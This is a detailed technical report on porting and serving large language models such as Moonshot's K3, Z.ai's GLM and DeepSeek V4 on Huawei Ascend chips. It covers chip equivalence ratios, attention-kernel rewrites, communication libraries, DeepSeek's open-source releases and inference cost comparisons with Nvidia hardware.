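The link speeds in the table measure different things for the 950 and the B300, so the 950's slightly higher figure does not show that its network is faster. Inside an NVL72 rack, all 72 chips can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips. Huawei's design links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups in the full machine. Each 950 can send 1 terabyte per second into this network, but data for a distant chip shares connections with other traffic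 and may arrive much more slowly. Nvidia has a similar problem outside the rack, where speed drops to a ninth, but its chips are faster, so more of the work can fit inside the rack.

At the September conference, Huawei's rotating chairman Wang Tao argued that large SuperPoDs are essential for training. He said communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary eight-chip servers. In a Huawei simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster used its chips 2.75 times as efficiently when built from 4,096-chip SuperPoDs as when built from eight-chip servers. Removing a 40% delay would make training only 1.67 times as fast, so Huawei must have assumed that communication takes at least 64% of the time, or included other improvements. The simulation also did not compare SuperPoDs with Nvidia's racks.

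### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that about 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, according to a leaked transcript from July 2026. Cunningham checked this four-to-one rate and found 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s per Blackwell chip. For the 910C, Cunningham's estimate works out at 2.9 to 3.2 "in full precision", which here appears to mean 16 bits. Dividing the figures in the specification table shows where these rates come from:

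| Measure | 910Cs per B300 | 950DTs per B300 | 950DTs per H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Speed at 8 bits | 3.0, using whole numbers | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Speed at 4 bits | 9, using 8-bit whole numbers | 6.7 | 1.0, with the H200 using 8 bits |
| Memory size | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Memory speed | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Cunningham does not state the precision behind the 950's rate. The B300, the slightly faster Blackwell chip in GB300 systems, is 4.6 times as fast as the 950 at 16 bits and 4.8 times as fast at 8 bits, so the rate could be based on either. The gap is widest at 4 bits, the newest format, where the B300 would be about 7.5 times as fast, because it triples its 8-bit speed while the 950 only doubles its own.

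The 910C's better rate comes from its 16-bit speed. If a model needs 8-bit floating point and the 910C has to run it at 16 bits, one B300 does the work of 5.8 910Cs, or 17 if the model needs 4 bits. Epoch AI measures chips in H100s, using 8-bit speed where a chip supports it and 16-bit speed for the 910C. By that measure, a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 as about half of one, although the 950DT is the better chip for a model in 8-bit floating point.

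Even for one pair of chips and one model, the rate changes between the two stages of inference. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. Ignoring for a moment that it needs several chips, reading a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes

2 × 104 billion × 100,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations

At top speed with 8-bit arithmetic, a B300 takes 4.6 seconds to read the prompt and a 950DT takes 20. If all the arithmetic can run at 4 bits, the times fall to 1.5 and 10 seconds. To write one token for one user, the chip mainly has to fetch 52 gigabytes of parameters, which takes a B300 6.5 milliseconds and a 950DT 13. One B300 is therefore as fast as two 950DTs at writing, and as fast as four to seven at reading.

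Liang's ratio of four Ascend chips to one Nvidia chip is a sensible average for inference. Cunningham's model gives a similar range for inference, three to five, but eight to ten for training, because large Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. These figures are estimates rather than measurements.

Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips are equal in memory speed per dollar. The Huawei price is a guess, and the comparison leaves out the cost of the extra links, space and power needed to run a larger number of Huawei chips.

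The computing power of Z.ai's 100,000 or more Chinese chips therefore depends heavily on which chips they are and the precision they work at. On paper, they would equal about 35,000 B300s if they were all 910Cs working at 16 bits, but about 15,000 if they were all 950DTs working at 4 bits. Moonshot sought a cluster of 8,000 chips in Europe. If those were B300s and the work ran at 16 or 8 bits, replacing them would take 33,000 to 35,000 950DTs, or more than 30 of the 1,024-chip SuperPoDs that Huawei has shown. Moonshot would need still more if Huawei's systems lost more time in training than Nvidia's.

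## What software has to be rewritten?

Most of the code a lab uses to build and run a model doesn't depend on the chip and needs only small edits to run on Ascend. The much smaller amount written for one make of chip takes the most work to move: custom kernels, the programs that exchange data between chips, and the adjustments that keep both running fast. A lab with an unusual model has more of this code, so Moonshot has more to rewrite than a lab whose model resembles DeepSeek's.

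| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend | What carries over | What takes engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model program | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Nearly all of the model's definition | Operations that the adapter lacks |
| Kernels | CUDA, CUTLASS, Triton | Ascend C, TileLang, Triton | The mathematics and the test cases | Rewriting and tuning every custom kernel |
| Communication | NCCL, DeepEP | HCCL, Ascend versions of DeepEP | Calls to standard operations | Custom exchanges and recovery from faults |
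| Training framework | Megatron | MindSpeed or MindSpore | Much with MindSpeed, less with MindSpore | New types of layer, splitting the model |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang | Handling of users' requests | Caches for new kinds of attention |
| Diagnostic tools | Nsight | MindStudio | The method | Learning the tools and finding the causes |

### From PyTorch to CANN

A PyTorch program specifies which device holds its data and does its calculations, which is "cuda" for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, adds a device called "npu", and an engineer can often change the name throughout a program automatically. When the program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch passes the request to the adapter, which picks a ready-made kernel from CANN's library and queues it on the chip. The code that defines the layers, prepares the data and sets the rules for adjusting parameters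 stays the same.

When the library has no kernel for an operation, the adapter can sometimes send the operation to the server's CPU. This gives the right answer, but copying the data off the chip and back can make the program very slow. Developers who moved DeepSeek V4 Flash to a pair of Ascend processors added a switch that stops the program when this happens, so that they would notice. They also had to fix more ordinary bugs in their program, which discarded small sets of weights it still needed and freed a table of position values while a kernel was still reading it.

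Huawei promised in 2025 to open-source CANN except for the compiler, for which it would publish only the interfaces. That makes it easier to fix operations Huawei has already written, but it helps less with operations a lab has just invented, such as Moonshot's attention mechanism.

### What Moonshot's attention kernel does

FlashKDA is Moonshot's set of kernels for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the linear attention in most of K3's layers. A KDA layer has many heads that work in parallel, and each keeps a table S of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a growing cache. An ordinary attention head with 128-number keys and values stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache outgrows the table's 16,384 numbers after 64 tokens.

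For every token, each head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all lists of 128 numbers. It also computes a strength β and a set of forget factors, which shrink each row of S. In the form SemiAnalysis gives, with S′ for the table after forgetting, the calculation is:

u = β (v − S′ᵀk)

S = S′ + k uᵀ

o = Sᵀq

S′ᵀk is the value the table currently returns for this key. The head compares it with the value the table should return, stores the correction u, and then uses the query to read out the answer o.

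In decode there is only one new token at a time, and a kernel can follow these lines almost literally. In prefill that would be very slow. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 steps in succession, each too small to occupy the chip's matrix circuits, so the prefill kernel works through the prompt in chunks. To see how, ignore forgetting, set β to 1 and call the table at the start of the chunk S₀. The first corrections are:

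u₁ = v₁ − S₀ᵀk₁

u₂ = v₂ − S₀ᵀk₂ − (k₁·k₂) u₁

u₃ = v₃ − S₀ᵀk₃ − (k₁·k₃) u₁ − (k₂·k₃) u₂

One matrix multiplication gives S₀ᵀk for every token in the chunk, and another gives the dot product of every pair of keys. Each correction depends on the ones before it, so the corrections form a triangular system of equations, which the kernel can solve by inverting a small triangular matrix. A few more multiplications then produce all the answers and the table for the next chunk.

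### Why nobody can just recompile it

Moonshot AI's *FlashKDA* (2026) requires CUDA 12.9 and an Nvidia chip from the Hopper generation or later, according to its documentation, so even Nvidia's older A100 can't run it. The code uses CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of building blocks for matrix kernels. Code at this level controls which threads copy a block of numbers into fast memory, which instruction multiplies it and where the results go.

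An Ascend chip has no direct equivalent for much of that. In the documentation for the Ascend version of TileLang, a language for writing kernels, the fast memory shared by an Nvidia chip's circuits corresponds to two separate buffers, one on the cube core and one on the vector core, and Nvidia's registers correspond to three more buffers that belong to the cube core. A compiler could translate individual instructions, but someone still has to decide where to put each table and when to move it.

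For one chunk of KDA, a natural division of the work would be:

| Step | Core |
|---|---|
| Add up the forget terms, take exponentials, scale the queries and keys | Vector |
| Multiply keys by keys and queries by keys | Cube |
| Remove the entries for later tokens and apply β | Vector |
| Invert the triangular matrix | Either |
| Compute the corrections and the answers | Cube |
| Shrink the old table and add the chunk's contribution | Vector and cube |

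The inversion shows the kind of choice an engineer faces. Suppose the chunk has 16 tokens, and A is the matrix that holds the products of each token's key with earlier keys. Vector cores can solve the system row by row, but that takes 15 steps that must wait for one another. Because A multiplied by itself 16 times is zero, there is also an exact formula:

(I + A)⁻¹ = (I − A)(I + A²)(I + A⁴)(I + A⁸)

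This needs only six small matrix multiplications, which suits the cube core, but it does more arithmetic in total, so engineers would have to try both. SGLang's library of Ascend kernels already contains a triangular inverse they could start from.

Work passes between the cube core and the vector cores several times per chunk. A fast kernel would therefore process several heads at once, with the cube core multiplying for one head while the vector cores compute exponentials for another. The Nvidia code contains none of this, since it was written for a different scheduling problem.

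### Checking that the numbers agree

A kernel with a bug may return plausible numbers that make the model slightly worse, rather than crash, so the tests matter almost as much as the kernel.

Moving KDA to a different chip can easily reintroduce a numerical overflow. To use matrix multiplication, kernels often split the forgetting between the two tables they multiply, scaling one by a very large exponential and the other by a very small one. The large exponential overflows a 32-bit number once its exponent passes about 88. In a trained Kimi Linear, an earlier model with KDA, the forget terms over one chunk can add up to about 60,000 in magnitude, so one factor becomes infinite, the other becomes zero, and their product is undefined. FlashKDA's interface includes a lower bound on each token's forget term, and that bound can be no lower than −5. Sixteen tokens at −5 add up to −80, which is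 just within the limit. If an Ascend engineer chose chunks of 32 tokens because they fill the cube core better, the sum could reach −160 and the same scaling would overflow.

Rounding is a more common problem. FlashKDA's tests pass only if its output exactly matches that of a slower reference version in PyTorch, so both must round in the same places and add in the same order. Order matters because the numbers have few digits. In the 16-bit format that FlashKDA uses for its inputs, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Cube cores may add in a different order from Nvidia's circuits, so an Ascend team would normally have to allow small differences and set a limit on them.

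Engineers usually feed both versions the same numbers and compare the results after every stage, so a large difference points to the faulty step. Difficult cases, such as very strong forgetting or several conversations packed into one batch, need their own tests. Then the engineers run the whole model with each version and compare the answers. For training, they also compare the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, over thousands of steps.

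Small programming choices can have large effects on a model's accuracy and memory use. AMD's *KDA ⇄ FLA Parity in Primus*, a guide to matching a reference version of KDA on AMD's chips, says that calculating one function at 32 bits instead of 16 removed about 0.2 of excess loss. If AMD measured the loss in the usual unit, the 16-bit version gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. The guide also says that changing how the program stored three tables reduced memory use from 184 to 155 gigabytes. Neither problem was a missing feature, and an engineer could have spent weeks looking for either.

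Huawei's MindStudio has tools for profiling and debugging kernels. One records when each kernel starts and stops, which shows whether the cube cores are waiting for data. Others check for invalid memory accesses, or save intermediate results so that engineers can compare them with those from an Nvidia run. These tools correspond roughly to Nvidia's Nsight tools, but far more engineers have used Nsight, and an obscure error message from CUDA is more likely to have an answer online.

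### Is there an Ascend version?

No known version of FlashKDA runs on Ascend. But the guide for serving all of K3's layers on Atlas servers shows that Ascend can run KDA, so somebody has written other kernels for it. The open library flash-linear-attention is a likely starting point. It uses FlashKDA where it can and otherwise falls back to a version written in Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, which is less tied to one make of chip.

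Moore Threads took that route for its own chips. According to Phoenix Technology, Moore Threads used a Triton version as a stable baseline for correctness and adapted prefill and decode separately. Moore Threads' *FlashKDA Compatibility Wrapper (flash_kda)* describes a package with the same name and commands as Moonshot's, so programs that call FlashKDA can run on Moore Threads' chips without edits, but Huawei has no known equivalent.

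To train on Ascend, Moonshot would need more than a copy of FlashKDA. The interface it had documented by June covers only the forward calculation, and FlashKDA is used automatically only in PyTorch's inference mode. Training also needs a backward kernel, which has its own numerical problems.

### Moving data between chips

Chips training a model together exchange data in a few standard ways. In the most common one, each chip computes its own corrections to the model's parameters, and every chip then receives the sum. Nvidia's library for these exchanges is NCCL, and Huawei's is HCCL. A PyTorch program can switch from one to the other by changing the library name it uses at startup.

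Leiphone's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包* (2026) warns that this is harder than it looks, because the two libraries differ in their commands, how message size affects their speed, and how they handle faults. A mistake in adapting one exchange can silently ruin an entire training run. For instance, if one chip in a thousand adds the wrong corrections, the run continues but the model learns badly.

Some connections between programs were also missing until recently. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates answers while another trains the model, and the second group must keep sending updated parameters to the first. vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026) record that the project added a way to send them through HCCL in June.

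Sending tokens to their experts is a less regular exchange. DeepSeek wrote DeepEP for this, and the SGLang project made an Ascend version before DeepSeek released its own. The 910C's limits affect this communication code as well as the arithmetic. The chip can calculate with only one 8-bit format, whole numbers, so SGLang's tests on a 384-chip SuperPoD sent tokens out in that format.

Moonshot's own library, *MoonEP*, evens out the work between chips. Suppose each chip holds 1,000 tokens and each token goes to 16 experts, as it does in K3. The average chip then receives 16,000 copies, but a chip with popular experts might receive 24,000, and the others would have to wait while it took 50% longer. MoonEP checks which experts the tokens are going to, places temporary copies of some experts on other chips, and gives every chip exactly 16,000. In the backward pass, it sends the corrections computed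 with these copies back to the chip where each expert belongs.

A kernel on the GPU recalculates this plan from the model's latest choices of experts. The same idea would work on Ascend, but it would need a new planning kernel and new code for fetching the experts' parameters, timed so that the transfer finishes before the chip needs them. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) says MoonEP was a key part of a claimed 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency, so Moonshot would have a strong reason to move it. No Ascend version is known. The lab could instead use DeepEP and look for another way to spread the load.

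### Training frameworks and serving engines

A training framework splits a large model among chips and schedules each chip's calculations. Many labs adapt Nvidia's open framework, Megatron. Huawei's MindSpeed lets a lab keep PyTorch and much of its Megatron code. MindSpore, the framework used for GLM-Image, replaces PyTorch as well, so a lab has to translate its model program and retrain its engineers. Using MindSpore gives Huawei more control over how the program uses the chip, but makes a later return to Nvidia harder. Moonshot already has PyTorch code, so MindSpeed is the obvious choice for it, and Huawei used MindSpeed for its cut-down version of K3.

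On the serving side, vLLM-Ascend is a plug-in that supplies only the code specific to Huawei's chips and leaves the rest to vLLM. This saves much work, but the plug-in's maintainers have to keep up with every change in a program that other people develop mainly for Nvidia. When a Moonshot engineer added KDA to vLLM in late 2025, the change also required changing a kernel for Ascend.

K3 needed deeper changes. Serving engines save work by reusing the cache when two prompts begin with the same text. An ordinary cache keeps separate entries for different tokens, so if the first 3,000 tokens match, the engine can reuse their entries whatever comes after them. KDA combines the tokens in a table that can't be wound back to 3,000 tokens once it has absorbed 5,000, so the engine can reuse that work only if it saved a copy of the table at or before the 3,000-token point. In a preview of its K3 support,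 vLLM (2026) described changes to the core of its caching system and named Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD as partners. Ascend users can adopt the same logic, but they need kernels that save and restore the tables.

The release history of the vLLM-Ascend plug-in gives some idea of the delays. *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026) reported full compatibility with Ascend on 24 April, the day DeepSeek V4 came out. An early branch of the plug-in could run the model, but the first regular release candidate with end-to-end support came on 3 June, 40 days after the model's release. Support for V4 on the Ascend 950 followed on 16 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and the plug-in added support for it on the two older generations of servers on 20 July.

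A model supported in a release can still run unreliably. In April the project still labelled its support for the Kimi K2 family and GLM-5 experimental. In June its list of known problems included errors, hangs and memory shortages with Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. These are the two labs' own models, and server hangs are unacceptable in a commercial service.

### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek saved other labs the most work. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of the tools it had already published for Nvidia's chips. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (Yang, 2026) lists the language TileLang and five libraries. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves data between chips, FlashMLA handles sparse attention, TileKernels covers routine calculations and DeepSelect picks out the data an operation needs.

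TileLang began at Peking University, and most of the kernels used to train DeepSeek V4 are written in it. A programmer describes how to cut a calculation into blocks, and the compiler schedules the copying and waiting. According to Leiphone, an experienced engineer may spend weeks tuning one matrix kernel by hand, and a kernel that takes more than 500 lines in CUDA takes about 30 in TileLang. Leiphone also says a bad kernel may reach only 20% of a chip's speed and a good one over 95%, though those figures look like illustrations rather than measurements. A lab whose kernels run at 20% needs four times as many chips as one whose kernels run at 80%.

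Much of a TileLang kernel can stay the same from one make of chip to another, because the compiler separates its general part from the part for each make. But the community's Ascend version has commands that refer to Ascend's own buffers, and the best block size depends on the size of those buffers. A kernel that runs on both Ascend and another chip may still need tuning for each, so the article overstates how portable the code is when it claims that one set can run on every chip.

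DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that in several key tests its libraries come close to the hardware's limits. That is strong evidence that DeepSeek has the parts for training on Ascend, but it doesn't show that a full training run works.

DeepSeek released its serving software, DeepInfer, on 20 October with support for both makes of chip, Phoenix Technology reported. On 1 December, DeepSeek added the production code it uses on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets Z.ai and Moonshot use the code commercially.

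DeepInfer's scheduler is a good example of work that others can copy. In an ordinary engine, the AI chip waits after each token while the server's processor records the result and prepares the next step. DeepInfer prepares the next step while the chip is still busy with the current one. Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！* (2026) explains why this is hard. The processor doesn't yet know how many tokens the current step will produce, so it has to reserve enough memory in advance and let the chip correct the lengths later. It also has to avoid freeing memory that the chip is still using, and one of the bugs in the V4 Flash port was a failure to do this. The scheduler's logic is the same on Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the Nvidia version keeps operations in order with CUDA's queues and signals, and an Ascend version needs Huawei's equivalents.

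DeepInfer also synchronizes large groups of chips. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 64 to 128 chips for decode, and every exchange of tokens must include all of them. The exchange would fail if some chips began processing a new prompt while the others were still generating answers. The chips therefore vote before they change stage, and a chip with no prompt to process runs an empty step.

The DeepInfer release has large gaps. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that it supports only one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and only one Huawei chip, the Ascend 950. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hasn't fully released the cache shared between machines, the program that coordinates prefill with decode, or the one that balances load between copies of the model. The cache matters most because it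 supplied 97.2% of input tokens in DeepSeek's own service, so the chips had to process only about 2,750 tokens of an average request of about 98,000. A lab that downloads DeepInfer gets a fast engine but has to build the shared cache itself.

### What is left for the two labs

Z.ai can probably reuse more of DeepSeek's new libraries than Moonshot can. GLM-5 adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, so FlashMLA should need relatively few changes, and DeepGEMM and DeepEP suit almost any large mixture-of-experts model. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses linear attention, which DeepSeek's libraries don't cover, but Z.ai already serves that model on Chinese chips and must have linear-attention kernels for them. If its chips come from several makers, Z.ai will still have to repeat some of the work for each, and DeepSeek's new libraries support only Huawei's.

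K3 has more parts that are Moonshot's own:

| Part of K3 | What Moonshot can reuse on Ascend | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | DeepGEMM | Tuning for K3's sizes and 4-bit weights |
| 896 experts | DeepEP | MoonEP's balancing |
| 24 conventional attention layers | Perhaps parts of FlashMLA | K3's gating, and attention that isn't sparse |
| 69 KDA layers | Triton code, SGLang's triangular inverse, existing serving support | Fast kernels for prefill, decode and the backward pass |
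| Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers | TileLang | The kernels themselves |
| Serving | vLLM-Ascend, DeepInfer's scheduler | Saving and restoring KDA's tables |

Moonshot has enough people who understand these kernels, since they wrote the originals. But they would have to learn a new chip while developing the next Kimi, and every change to the new model's design could add to the work. The estimate that a move to Ascend takes at least 50% more time and cost predates DeepSeek's December release. It now looks high for a model close to DeepSeek's, at least for serving, but not for K3.

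AI models may take over some of this work. *AscendKernelGen*, a paper from January 2026, found that general-purpose models almost never wrote a complex Ascend kernel that worked. Given ten attempts at each of the harder tasks, a model trained on Ascend examples wrote code that compiled for 95.5% of them and gave correct results for 64.3%. *AscendCraft*, from the same month, had a model write each kernel in a simpler language and then translate it. About 90% of the kernels were correct, but only 46% were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard ones.

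Coding models have improved a lot since then, and both labs make good ones. These papers also tested fairly standard operations, for which a correct answer is easy to obtain. An AI system can try hundreds of versions of a KDA kernel overnight if it has a reliable test. Such a system helps less with a fault that appears only after a week of training on thousands of chips.

### Is Ascend's software mature?

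SemiAnalysis considers Ascend's software already mature. The best evidence for that view is DeepSeek's service, which runs on Ascend 950s and handles heavy traffic from paying customers.

Some less favourable accounts come from people who want Huawei to succeed. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told Science and Technology Daily that calling a model "adapted" to a Chinese chip often used to mean only that it ran. Liu Dingding, an analyst whom the state-run Global Times quoted praising DeepInfer, said that developers for Ascend had faced high barriers and slow returns. The vLLM-Ascend bug list gives more specific examples of problems.

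New models are hard to run well at first on any platform except the one their developers used, so Huawei's early difficulties aren't unusual. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips in the first days after its release, and that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. Moonshot and the vLLM project worked with Nvidia and AMD to prepare K3 before its release, whereas the Ascend work seems to have come mostly from Huawei.

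SemiAnalysis's judgement is reasonable for a DeepSeek model on an Ascend 950, after months of joint work by DeepSeek and Huawei engineers, but it is too generous for K3, which still had only experimental support on Ascend in July.

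## How fast and how cheaply do models run on Ascend?

In DeepSeek's own service, one Ascend 950DT does a little over a third as much work as a competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200. Whether Ascend is cheap or expensive to use depends on what each chip costs in China, where Nvidia's are scarce. Z.ai claims its Chinese chips already match imported ones on cost, but it has published too little for anyone to check. No speed is known for Moonshot's K3 on any Ascend chip.

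### Measuring speed and cost

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* distinguishes two kinds of speed. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that one chip handles for all its users together. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Throughput and the chip's hourly cost give the cost per token:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ millions of tokens it produces in an hour

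A chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens in an hour:

$2 ÷ 3.6 ≈ $0.56 per million tokens

A chip at half the price and half the speed costs the same per token:

$1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ $0.56 per million tokens

Even at the same cost per token, a lab needs twice as many of the slower chips, and has to find, house and connect them.

The same chip can also have very different costs per token. In decode, all the users in a batch share each fetch of the model's parameters. Adding users spreads the cost of that fetch, but makes each step longer, so everyone's answer arrives more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · GB300 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* gives results for one model, in 8-bit numbers, on Nvidia's GB300:

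| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4,610 | $0.14 |
| 229 | 1,782 | $0.36 |
| 333 | 1,030 | $0.62 |

The chip costs about $2.30 an hour in every row. Serving each user 2.7 times as fast makes a token 4.4 times as expensive, so comparing two chips' cost per token means little unless both serve users at the same speed.

The length of the requests matters too. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B300* reports a cost of $0.056 at 50 tokens per second per user, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For requests like these, counting both prompts and answers gives nine times as many tokens as counting only answers, so the cost per token is a ninth as much.

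### What Z.ai claims

In its interim results in August, Z.ai said its inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. It also said that its service for GLM-5.3-Flash performed three times as well as an initial version on the same Chinese chips, and that the cost per token for coding on those chips had become comparable to that of "mainstream imported GPUs".

Z.ai built its serving engine on SGLang. The engine runs prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, so one user's long prompt doesn't delay other users' answers, and engineers can choose a different batch size for each stage.

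Z.ai also says it traded "compute for bandwidth and communication for memory", without explaining how. Quantization, one of its listed methods, can trade compute for bandwidth if the chip has to expand the smaller numbers before using them. Multi-token prediction, which Z.ai also uses, makes the same trade. A small add-on to the model guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks all the guesses in one step, so one fetch of the parameters can yield two or three tokens. Trading communication for memory probably means dividing a user's cache among several chips, which saves memory on each but requires fast links between them, such as those in Z.ai's own network.

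An AI agent running on GLM-5.3 helped write and tune the kernels and, according to Z.ai's interim results, halved their development time.

Z.ai did not describe the initial version against which it measured the threefold gain. Elsewhere in the document, it called the same gain a "300% improvement", which would normally mean a fourfold gain. Either would be ordinary for a new model. When Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's chips, they saw a threefold gain on the B300 in less than a week. On the B200, software changes alone raised throughput about 1.7-fold in six weeks.

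The 80% fall may owe more to the model than to the chips. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion parameters per token, compared with about 40 billion for GLM-5. That change alone removes about 55% of the arithmetic. Together with a threefold gain from software, it would reduce the cost by 85%:

18 ÷ 40 ÷ 3 = 0.15

This explanation doesn't require any improvement in the chips, but it is only one possibility because Z.ai did not say which models it was comparing.

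The claim of equal cost is the hardest to assess, because Z.ai named neither the imported GPU nor the maker of its own chips. Matching an H20 would be much easier than matching a B300. If the disputed Qingyang contract is genuine, a B300 server in China rents for about 4.5 times the US rate, so a far slower Chinese chip could match its cost per token. The claim covers only coding, where a server can reuse much of its earlier work.

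Z.ai had made a similar claim in March, describing the efficiency of its GLM models on domestic chips as comparable to that of top global chips, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The March claim was about earlier models, so it does not contradict the later one. But "comparable" seems to be a loose term, because if performance tripled after March, the domestic chips should have been well ahead of the global ones by August.

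### What the margin suggests

Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was 26.4% in the first half of 2026. Its cloud business had a margin of 24.6%, up from 18.9% for 2025 as a whole. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the other figures would suggest. In 2025, each yuan of cloud revenue cost Z.ai about 0.81 yuan to earn. The company says its average API price, the price developers pay to use its models, has roughly doubled since January. If that price rise and the 80% cost reduction had applied to the whole cloud business, the cost would have fallen to

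0.81 × 0.2 ÷ 2.01 ≈ 0.08 yuan

and the margin would have been about 92%.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The margin covers January to June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August. Z.ai also sells subscriptions, which don't charge for each token, and may be paying for chips that sit idle part of the day. Second-half results will be a better test. If the cloud margin stays near 25% without large price cuts, the 80% figure must apply to only a small part of Z.ai's serving costs.

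### Tests with more detail

Other companies have published more about how they tested:

| Test | Model | Chips | Precision | Length of requests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, June | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300s in a 72-chip rack | 4-bit experts, 8-bit attention | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | $0.156 per million output tokens |
| SemiAnalysis, June | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Probably 16 950DTs | Not known | Not known | A timeline, with no throughput |
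| DeepSeek, December | V4.1 Flash | 950DTs in what appears to be a 128-chip system | Not known | 98,440 tokens in, on average | 138 tokens per second for each answer |
| MiniMax, December | M4 | 950DTs, number not known | Not known | Not known | 1,589 tokens per second per chip |

SemiAnalysis measured the GB300's cost when serving each user 50 tokens per second with multi-token prediction. At $2.30 an hour, that cost implies about 4,100 output tokens per second per chip. This is a useful benchmark for Ascend, but Shan and colleagues did not publish an Ascend result to compare with it.

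For the 950DT, they analysed a trace, or timeline, of the kernels the chip ran during three decode steps. It showed that good scheduling left little time wasted. The chips exchanged tokens between experts while doing other calculations, and the expert that works on every token ran entirely in parallel with the others. The chip's small general-purpose processors planned the attention work in advance, which avoided a round trip to the server's CPU. The trace doesn't measure how many tokens the chips produced.

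Huawei's benchmarks are hard to compare with others because they give the time per decode step. With multi-token prediction, the number of tokens per step depends on how many guessed tokens the full model accepts. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and yields 2.5 tokens, the speed is 125 tokens per second. On text that is harder to predict, the same step might yield 1.5 tokens, or 75 per second. Shan and colleagues think this is a fair way to report speed because customers can use their own acceptance rates. They promised a direct comparison of Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200, but no results are known.

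### DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek's comparison, published on 1 December, is the most useful because it used the same model, V4.1 Flash, on both Ascend and a rival chip. DeepSeek called the rival only a "competitor". Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, says it is probably a B200 or GB200, since DeepSeek's software supports that generation of Nvidia chips.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend's share |
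|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one answer, with few users | 332 | about 353 | 94% |
| New prompt tokens per second per chip | 26,030 | about 78,000 | 33% |
| Answer tokens per second per chip | not known | not known | 42% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The shares in the first three rows come from CFi's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a short digest of the announcement. The revenue figures use DeepSeek's off-peak prices and assume the chips are 80% busy. DeepSeek charges users the same price whichever chip handles the request, so the revenue row effectively measures work done. The figures come from two hours on DeepSeek's live service, so they reflect real use but may not be typical of a whole week.

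The gap between the Ascend and Nvidia chips was 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256, according to TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. With few users, much of each step is spent on delays that faster arithmetic can't shorten, such as waiting for data from other chips. More users mean far more arithmetic, which the Nvidia chip does faster. The larger gap matters more because a lab has to run its chips with many users to produce tokens cheaply.

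Even the near-tie with few users may make Ascend look more competitive than it is. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported that in November a single user of V4.1 Flash got 848 tokens per second from a GB300 rack. The test conditions were probably different, but the result suggests that the competitor's 353 was well below what Nvidia's best systems can do.

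TMTPost calculates that the Ascend chip achieves 36.9% of its competitor's performance with 17.9% of the arithmetic speed, and credits software for the difference. DeepSeek's attention kernels partly support this. According to Zhao, the prefill kernel runs at 425 trillion operations per second on an Ascend 950, which is 98.5% of the chip's peak, and at 1,350 trillion on a B200. If both chips calculate at 16 bits, the B200 reaches only 60% of its peak. So for this operation, the Ascend is nearly a third as fast as the B200, with about a fifth of its peak speed. Memory speed also explains part of Ascend's result, because decode depends mostly on it and the gap there is only about twofold.

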